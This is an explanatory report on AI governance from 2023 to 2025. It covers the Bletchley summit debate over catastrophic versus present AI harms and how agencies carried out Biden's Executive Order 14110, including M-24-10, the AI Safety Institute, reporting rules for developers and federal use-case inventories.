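The foundations, which included Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, promised more money than Britain had initially given its frontier taskforce. As private funders, they could pay for research and advocacy on wrongful arrests or biased hiring, but they could not make a police department or an employer change its software.

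The military declaration dated from February, and only the endorsements were new. The 30 countries endorsing it included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, which agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the same day.

### Tension with the hosts

Welcoming Harris to Downing Street that evening, Sunak called the speech "incredibly significant", according to the White House transcript. He also told a Politico podcast that he was pleased about the timing of both the speech and Biden's order, and denied that Washington had upstaged him.

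Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) reported that some British executives and lawmakers disagreed and suspected Washington of trying to overshadow the summit. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early," a source in Britain's technology department told Reuters. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing "insensitive" in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

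A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans for the new American institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. The institute could look like another attempt to compete because Sunak had announced what he called the world's first such institute only the week before, and The National (2023) described the American one as an imitation. Allen's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) had also announced Harris's speech in advance, on October 26, the day of Sunak's own speech on AI.

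The two governments seem to have coordinated their announcements while still competing for attention. According to Bloomberg, Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press coverage, and her team was pleased with the result. Her aides told Politico that they wanted the American approach to be a blueprint for every country, including Britain. Politico's report, which the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reprints, called the speech a "gentle rebuke" to a summit preoccupied with "unrealized existential risks".

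Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, replied that people made too much of the distinction between short-term and long-term risks. Companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful, he said, so the risks from those models were near-term too. He was right that frontier risks might arrive soon, but Harris was mostly complaining about harm AI had already done to people, many of whom had never encountered a frontier model.

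Harris told reporters on November 2 that the United States had made "a great impact" on the discussions. There is little evidence of how much the speech itself contributed. The chair's summary that day came close to her position on current harms, but British officials had already widened the program before her office announced the speech.

### Who liked the speech

Republicans mocked the speech. The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that the Republican National Committee had circulated a clip of Harris discussing disinformation and AI's benefits for the climate. The Spectator's reviewer took extinction more seriously than Harris seemed to, and complained that "not everything is about civil rights". The complaint is partly fair, because Harris never discussed bioweapons and cyberattacks after her opening remarks, although some of the policies she described would apply to them.

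When Harris became a likely presidential candidate in July 2024, people with quite different worries found something to praise in the speech. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* described her candidacy as probably good news for supporters of regulation, because she had acknowledged AI's existential risks and called for laws to address them. The Tech Oversight Project, which advocates tighter rules for technology companies, praised her for protecting Americans from harms "that are happening right now". It had earlier led a coalition of labor, competition and tech safety advocates in thanking her for drawing attention to those harms.

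## The open letter and the claim that catastrophic risk displaces present harms

On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. Two days later, Harris also argued for more attention to present harms, but the signatories had gone further, accusing technology companies of using the summit to shape their own rules.

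### The letter

According to the TUC, the signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla, academics and members of the House of Lords. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also signed.

The letter's signatories wrote that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called it a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from frontier systems. They added that the corporations that built those systems were trying to shape the rules, and that a handful of large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

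The open letter's examples of present harm were people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance, and software that predicts crime. Few of these require a frontier model, so even the roundtable on society that officials added in October would have left most of them out.

The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they did not ask Sunak to ignore catastrophic risk. They wanted affected communities to have an equal say. They proposed no particular law or test, which probably made it easier for so many groups to sign.

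The coordinators were blunter in their own statements. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI's future shouldn't be up to "tech bros and politicians" alone. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale".

The critics also had their own events. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, all three coordinating groups were due to speak on October 31 at the AI and Society Forum, held at the Wellcome Collection, a London museum. The AI Fringe, a week of public talks, had opened in London on October 30. Connected by Data brought a small panel of randomly chosen members of the public to hear the talks and make recommendations. These events gave the critics an audience but no part in negotiating the Bletchley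 Declaration.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The letter and the statements around it combined three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Displacement:** attention is limited, so attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms | Officials or funders cut work on present harms as they take up catastrophic risk | Both kinds of work grow, or the new work replaces something else |
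| **Corporate interest:** companies favor talk of catastrophe because it postpones rules on their current products | Lobbying or internal documents that use future dangers as a reason to delay present rules | Companies' positions on catastrophic risk differ, or they accept rules on current products |
| **Exclusion:** people whom AI had harmed had no real part in the summit | A guest list without them, and an agenda they could not influence | Invitations, and changes made at their request |

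The letter's claim of exclusion is the easiest to check and is mostly right, and "selective and limited" was a fair description of participation. The government did not shut out its critics entirely, since Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both signed the letter and attended the summit. Officials had also held two dozen events beforehand and widened the agenda somewhat in response. But the published list of attendees included no trade union, and inviting a research institute is not the same as inviting people whom software has fired or misidentified.

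### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

The best test of displacement in public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

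Each experiment had four groups. One read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in five news headlines with short introductions, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

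The headlines on existential risk did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern about one danger displaces concern about another, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. These were the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
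|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of observing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by luck.

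Only one row fits the displacement claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just misses the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The larger third study did not find this drop. Its change of +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But the third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and its participants rated every statement in each category, rather than only one as in the second study. The second study's result may therefore not be pure noise.

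In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that reading a frightening story about extinction makes people stop thinking about bias. The paper's title is less cautious than Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

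But the experiments provide little evidence about officials. Participants can rate every danger nine out of ten without having to choose among them, as a minister with one bill to introduce would. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending months in meetings with the heads of AI companies. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Some surveys do cover officials, such as the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, but local officials didn't write Biden's order or the summit's agenda.

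### Attention in the news and in government

Newspapers gave most other kinds of AI risk more attention than existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of coverage in 27 countries, found that societal risks received the most attention, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, above only environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than academic researchers did.

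Overall worry about AI also grew. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found more language about danger in news coverage after the chatbot's release, including more references to unspecified "AI risks". If total attention can grow, one danger can gain attention without another losing it. But vague warnings make displacement harder to measure, because "AI risk" could mean a biased hiring tool or a pandemic.

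Government documents are closer to what the critics were worried about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 24 risks. Security, technical robustness and governance failures received more attention than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. Health care and finance received relatively little attention, although a panel of 272 experts considered both highly vulnerable.

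This gives the signatories only weak support. Security and robustness cover more than catastrophic risk, since a leak of hospital records is also a security failure. The collection mostly leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination, which protect people whether or not a company used AI. Hung and colleagues also pooled six years of documents, so their totals cannot show whether one subject grew as another shrank.

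Many American states set up committees to study AI that paid more attention to its benefits than to its risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state committees that had published one and found that their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. The committees mostly treated each risk in isolation, while academic researchers stress how the technology interacts with society.

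US senators from both parties introduced a bill against deceptive election deepfakes in September 2023, months after the extinction statement. Biden's order the following month devoted about as much text to present harms as to frontier safety, though it placed firmer duties on companies in the frontier sections. Neither fact fits the strong claim that concern about catastrophic risk pushed present harms off the agenda. It is harder to rule out that present harms would have received more attention without the alarm about extinction, because nobody knows what Congress or the White House would have done in that case.

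Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". That August, the Ford Foundation had given her organization $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. One group's grants aren't enough to show whether money moved away from work on present harms, especially since foundations may plan them many months ahead, but they don't suggest a sudden loss of funding.

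The critics' best evidence comes from Britain. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024), records that the committee wanted more deliberate attention to near-term risks. The committee supported the government's overall approach, so its criticism carries some weight.

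The Lords committee also wanted a more positive vision of AI's opportunities. In a hearing transcribed by UK Parliament, its chair questioned the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and relayed the complaint that ministers had begun 2023 talking about opportunity and then moved toward safety and risk. So in Britain, catastrophic risk also displaced some enthusiasm about AI.

### Whether talk of catastrophe served the companies

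A company selling a chatbot may well prefer a debate about future models to a rule on its current one. Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing products. This would be displacement within the companies, although technology firms were laying off many kinds of staff at the time.

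OpenAI's lobbying partly fits the corporate-interest claim. In 2022 it told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under their proposed AI law. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. OpenAI was seeking lighter rules on an existing product and stricter ones on future systems. But its argument about GPT-3, that the risk depended on how customers used the model, had nothing to do with extinction.

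*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and finds each doubtful. One version holds that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The paper notes that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because these damage their brands. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but this concern does not depend on any claim about extinction.

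Companies' interests also differed. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions crowd out "proximate challenges." He was making the displacement claim, and his company, which released model weights openly, had much to lose from strict rules on frontier models. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, whether the claim is Meta's about displacement or OpenAI's about catastrophic risk.

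There was still a danger that companies would capture their regulators. The Lords committee called it "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). A government that depends on companies for access to unreleased models, as Britain's did, has a reason to avoid offending them whichever risk it is studying.

### Foundation money in Washington

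In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized Politico's findings for Fortune. Fellows worked for the three senators assisting Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI, and for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules on existing products.

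The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside institutions lend staff to the government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, placed many such fellows. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a nonprofit help lawmakers understand A.I* describes Horizon's purpose as supplying technical expertise that policymakers lack. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because a senator with no other AI specialist on staff will learn a great deal from a fellow, including the fellow's view of what matters. The technology industry had far more money, however. Lazzaro notes that five of the largest companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

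That December, Politico reported that RAND, a large policy research organization, had helped to write Biden's order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the report's main allegations in a 2024 letter to RAND. He wrote that RAND staff had reportedly supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duties for frontier developers. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

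Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023. Of this, $10.5 million came in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to the funder's own record, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the October gift as he chose, and he put it toward a technology policy training program, a graduate school, research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Matheny had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

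RAND replied that it had offered only initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. His staff could still have had a large role, and Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown research center, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it, so a donor was not paying an official. Buchanan said he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

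These reports show that people worried about catastrophic risk had unusually good access, some of it through a donor with a financial stake in an AI company. RAND's drafts may explain much of the content of Section 4. But the reports don't show that anyone removed or weakened a civil rights provision to make room for it, as displacement would require. Cruz argued that the order's safety provisions were a cover for censoring speech. He dismissed both kinds of harm as a pretext and did not want to restore attention to present harms.

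### The case that the two agendas support each other

Critics of the displacement claim argue that many measures serve both purposes. A government that can demand test results, commission independent audits and collect reports of serious incidents can use those powers for a chatbot that helps with pathogens or for one that gives worse medical advice to Black users. Liability works similarly, since a developer that must pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to prevent harms of every size, at least while it can afford the damages. (No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so liability works less well there.)

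*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the Zurich experiments, makes the general point in its title. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that present harms can raise the risk of extinction by making other dangers worse. For example, recommendation software that spreads false medical claims might weaken a country's response to an engineered pandemic. On this view, work on disinformation also helps reduce catastrophic risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

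Lazar and Nelson also rejected the split. They argued that the technical agenda of AI safety was inadequate even for advanced systems, because a model's dangers depend on the companies, laws and people around it as well as on its code. A laboratory test may show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but it won't show whether the developer will release the model anyway when a competitor is ahead. Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology and its social setting together. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise counts all efforts to prevent harm from AI as safety work, and argues for judging each effort on its merits.

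Others thought that merging the subjects would damage both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names. Albergotti feared that bioweapons work would suffer if conservatives came to see all AI safety as "woke". Nelson, Lazar's co-author, replied that "AI safety" had always covered a broad range of harms and that Britain had tried to narrow it. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected instead that even Harris's broad definition kept policy tied to safety.

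AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. With so little contact, the two groups may come to see each other mainly as competitors for money and attention, even when their proposals overlap.

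Another argument for attending to catastrophic risk is that governments had neglected it. In 2022 the White House had a blueprint for protecting people from automated decisions, but no American developer had a legal duty to tell the government that a model could help with a biological weapon. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is sound and justifies giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't determine how much. The officials who had neglected catastrophic risk had not provided much money for work on bias either.

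The details of each measure also affect how many tools the agendas share. A test for pathogen design needs biologists and a secure laboratory, while a test for biased tenant screening needs applicants' records and a comparison of rejection rates. The same law can authorize both tests, but only if its drafters include them. Biden's order, for example, left bias out of its interim reporting rules.

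## Which parts of the order were carried out before January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than 15 months. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than 100 in all. For frontier models, agencies conducted a mandatory survey of developers, set up a testing institute with little money, and began a reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finished. They also addressed present harms by setting binding safeguards for the government's own AI and issuing extensive guidance for everyone else.

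### What "completed" meant

The White House relied on agencies' own reports. Stanford HAI's researchers looked for separate public evidence and often couldn't find it. After 90 days, the White House counted 21 requirements with deadlines as complete. Stanford HAI confirmed that agencies had fully carried out 11 and made progress on eight, but could not confirm any progress on the other two. At 180 days, the researchers could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%, according to their *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. They last updated their assessments in June 2024, before the deadlines at 270 and 365 days.

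Some unconfirmed tasks may have been finished, since an agency could send the president a report without publishing it. The Justice Department's report on AI in criminal justice was due on October 29, 2024, but did not become public until December.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, could inspect internal documents and interview officials. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined. But GAO had picked requirements with clear deliverables, all of them about managing the government's AI and hiring people to work on it, and two only required an agency to "consider" something.

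One of the 13 "fully implemented" actions, a framework for deciding which new cloud technologies the government should approve first, was finished late. It was due in January 2024, and the General Services Administration issued it on June 27. In April, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) had already counted it and every other 90-day action as complete, presumably because a draft existed.

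An agency could also complete a task without changing anything outside the government. Biden had told Commerce only to propose a rule that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed one in January 2024, and Stanford HAI records that the White House marked the task as implemented. Commerce had not finalized the rule a year later, so no cloud company had to report anything under it.

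### Reports from frontier developers

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that it thought were developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It later confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey. The survey was the first time the government had used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their models' safety.

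Little more about the reporting is public. The Commerce Department did not say which companies had to answer, and the Defense Production Act generally keeps their answers confidential. The White House said the reporting requirement had been implemented, while Stanford HAI called it "in progress", partly because companies were supposed to keep reporting.

The rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have required a company to email the department each quarter if, within the next six months, it planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. Commerce would then send questions on the matters listed in the order. The company would have 30 days to reply, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to answer a follow-up question. Once it had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row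 before it could stop reporting.

Commerce estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies had to report, the most Commerce expected, each would spend about 330 hours, which is very little for a firm that can afford a model that must be reported. The department also proposed to narrow the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

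The public had until October 11 to comment. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

NIST also had not finished its guidance on testing dual-use foundation models for misuse. It published a draft in July 2024 and another in January 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) nevertheless lists all the 270-day actions as complete. Because the guidance was not final, the order's interim list of test subjects still applied, and that list left out bias. Commerce repeated the same subjects when it explained its proposed rule.

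### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department named the leaders of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, with Elizabeth Kelly as director. In April it appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that fiscal year. Britain had initially given its frontier taskforce more than ten times as much, although that money was for more than one year.

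The institute had no legal power to demand access to models, so it needed the companies' consent. On August 29 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. No other developer had signed one by January 2025.

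Under the agreements, the two institutes published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Neither evaluation covered discrimination, although the White House had said in 2023 that the US institute would write technical guidance on it.

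On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, made the institute the center of the government's work on testing advanced models. It required the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell three months after Biden left office. A companion framework prohibited some military and intelligence uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for some others.

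### M-24-10 and the government's own AI

The order's most demanding product on present harms was M-24-10, a memorandum that OMB, the White House budget office, issued on March 28, 2024. In the document, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), gave agencies until December 1 to put safeguards around AI that affects people's rights or safety, "or else stop using" it.

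AI is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization that significantly affects their civil rights, their opportunities or their access to important services. It is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and a system can be both. Young also wrote that no system was too simple to count, so even a basic scoring program was covered if it had learned from past cases, although programs that only followed rules written by people were excluded.

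Agencies had to follow nine practices for both classes and six more for rights-impacting AI. These were the main ones:

| Practice | What the agency had to do | Which AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Record the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks | Both |
| Real-world testing | Test it in conditions as close as possible to actual use | Both |
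| Independent evaluation | Have officials who did not help develop the system review it | Both |
| Monitoring | Watch for new problems, with a human review at least once a year | Both |
| Public notice | Describe the system in plain language and tell people likely to be affected | Both |
| Discrimination testing | Compare accuracy across demographic groups, and stop using the system if the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination | Rights-impacting |
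| Notice of a decision | Tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and about any right to appeal | Rights-impacting |
| Human review | Let people contest the result before a person, where practicable | Rights-impacting |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Rights-impacting |

An appendix lists uses that agencies had to presume were in one of the two classes, including medical diagnosis, control of power grids, face matching by law enforcement and crime forecasting. This partly filled a gap in the order, which had set no interim limit on federal investigators. A federal agency now had to test its face-matching software or stop using it, though it did not have to offer an opt-out in criminal investigations. The rules still did not cover local police, intelligence agencies or national security systems.

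### Ways around the deadline

An agency's chief AI officer could decide, after a written risk assessment, that a use on the presumed list did not meet the definition. The officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. A waiver had no fixed end, but the agency had to recertify it every year and normally publish a summary. The officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and so had some reason to be lenient. OMB could also extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year.

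The phrase "principal basis" was more open to dispute. For example, the Social Security Administration's Insight software flags possible problems in disability decisions, and analysts use it when they recommend whether to uphold or reverse a decision. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20% of the staff who used Insight reported problems with its accuracy.

Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, argued that Insight was rights-impacting because it could affect someone's benefits. Someone who loses disability payments after a mistaken flag is harmed just as much if an analyst read the flag first. An official could object that the software only helps a person make the decision, and M-24-10 doesn't fully settle how much influence makes an output a principal basis for a decision.

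Tobin-Miyaji, who works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, also looked for the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by September 23, 2024. Only 31 of 50 agencies had posted one. Compliance was higher among large agencies, 86% of which had submitted a plan or a statement about their use of AI by October. Many plans mostly repeated the memorandum. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to describe the barriers to using AI responsibly, and wrote that it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

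### What the inventories showed

Agencies also had to publish lists of their AI uses. On January 23, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* contained 2,133 uses, of which agencies had classed 351 as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. More than three quarters of the 351 were at two departments:

| Agency | AI uses listed | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
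|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| All 41 agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

Much of Veterans Affairs' AI affects patients, which is unsurprising because the department runs hospitals. But four uses out of 271 is very low for the department responsible for Medicare, and may partly reflect how narrowly its officials read the definitions.

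An earlier version of the inventory, from December 2024, listed 124 fewer rights- or safety-impacting uses, for a total of 227. The Justice Department had exactly 124. Burgan's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* also ranked Homeland Security second that month with 34, but it would have ranked lower if Justice's uses had been counted. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI and the federal prisons, therefore seems to have been missing from the first published totals.

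The compliance figures from December 2024 are hard to interpret. Federal chief information officer Clare Martorana (2025) reported in *AI in Action* that by December 16, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. Martorana added that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

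Burgan reported 206 extensions. If they were all for the 227 uses then on the list, about nine in ten had extra time for at least one safeguard, which is more than "select cases" suggests. Both figures can still be right, because an agency could finish its impact assessment and get an extension for something else, or ask for more time in October and finish by December. But most of these systems probably did not have all the safeguards by the deadline, and the extensions could run well into the next administration.

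M-24-10 did more than anything else produced under the order to make officials examine AI already in use. Agencies completed well over 100 impact assessments within nine months, although the totals don't show how thorough the assessments were or how many systems agencies stopped using.

### Guidance for landlords, employers, hospitals and lenders

Most of the order's guidance on present harms explained existing laws. In April 2024 the Department of Labor published a bulletin on how wage law applies to monitoring software and a guide for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. In May it published voluntary principles for employers. The same month, the housing department told landlords they remained responsible for discriminatory tenant screening even when a screening company's software made the recommendation. Two other departments advised states on automated decisions about public benefits.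 None of these documents was binding on landlords, employers or states.

The health department issued a binding rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The White House counted this among the 180-day actions. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals, doctors and insurers covered by the law to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

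That duty would probably not have covered the health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because the algorithm used no data on race. The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools could still apply once someone noticed the disparity.

Two other measures were binding. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, so most such calls are illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling made it easier to sue companies behind fake-voice calls, but it gives foreign criminals who are already committing fraud little reason to stop. That summer, six financial regulators required mortgage lenders to check that their home-valuation software complies with laws against discrimination.

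Biden's order was only partly responsible for these rules. The health department had proposed its rule in 2022, the mortgage regulators had proposed theirs in June 2023, and all three measures relied on older statutes.

### One list for both kinds of risk

On July 26, 2024, NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which Biden had ordered as a companion to the agency's AI risk framework. The profile lists 12 risks of generative AI without ranking them. They include harmful bias, false statements by models, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, abusive sexual images, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile does not list loss of human control over AI as a separate risk.

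NIST suggests more than 200 actions and notes which risks each one addresses. A developer could therefore, in principle, use one testing program for both bias and dangerous biological knowledge. But the profile is voluntary, and NIST does not say how a company with limited money should choose among the 12 risks.

### How easily each product could be undone

None of these products was a statute, and many depended on the president or on officials whom the president could replace:

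| Product | Legal form | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Presidential order under the Defense Production Act | The president's signature |
| Rule on quarterly reports | Proposal | Nothing, because Commerce could simply leave it unfinished |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST | A decision by the commerce secretary |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | Withdrawal by either side |
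| National security memorandum | Presidential directive | A new directive |
| M-24-10 | OMB memorandum | A new memorandum, which OMB issued in 2025 |
| Housing and labor guidance, NIST profile | Advice | Withdrawal by the agency |
| Ruling on AI voices in robocalls | Interpretation of a statute by an independent commission | A vote of the commission, or a court ruling |
| Health and mortgage rules | Final regulations | A new rulemaking with public comment, a court ruling or an act of Congress |

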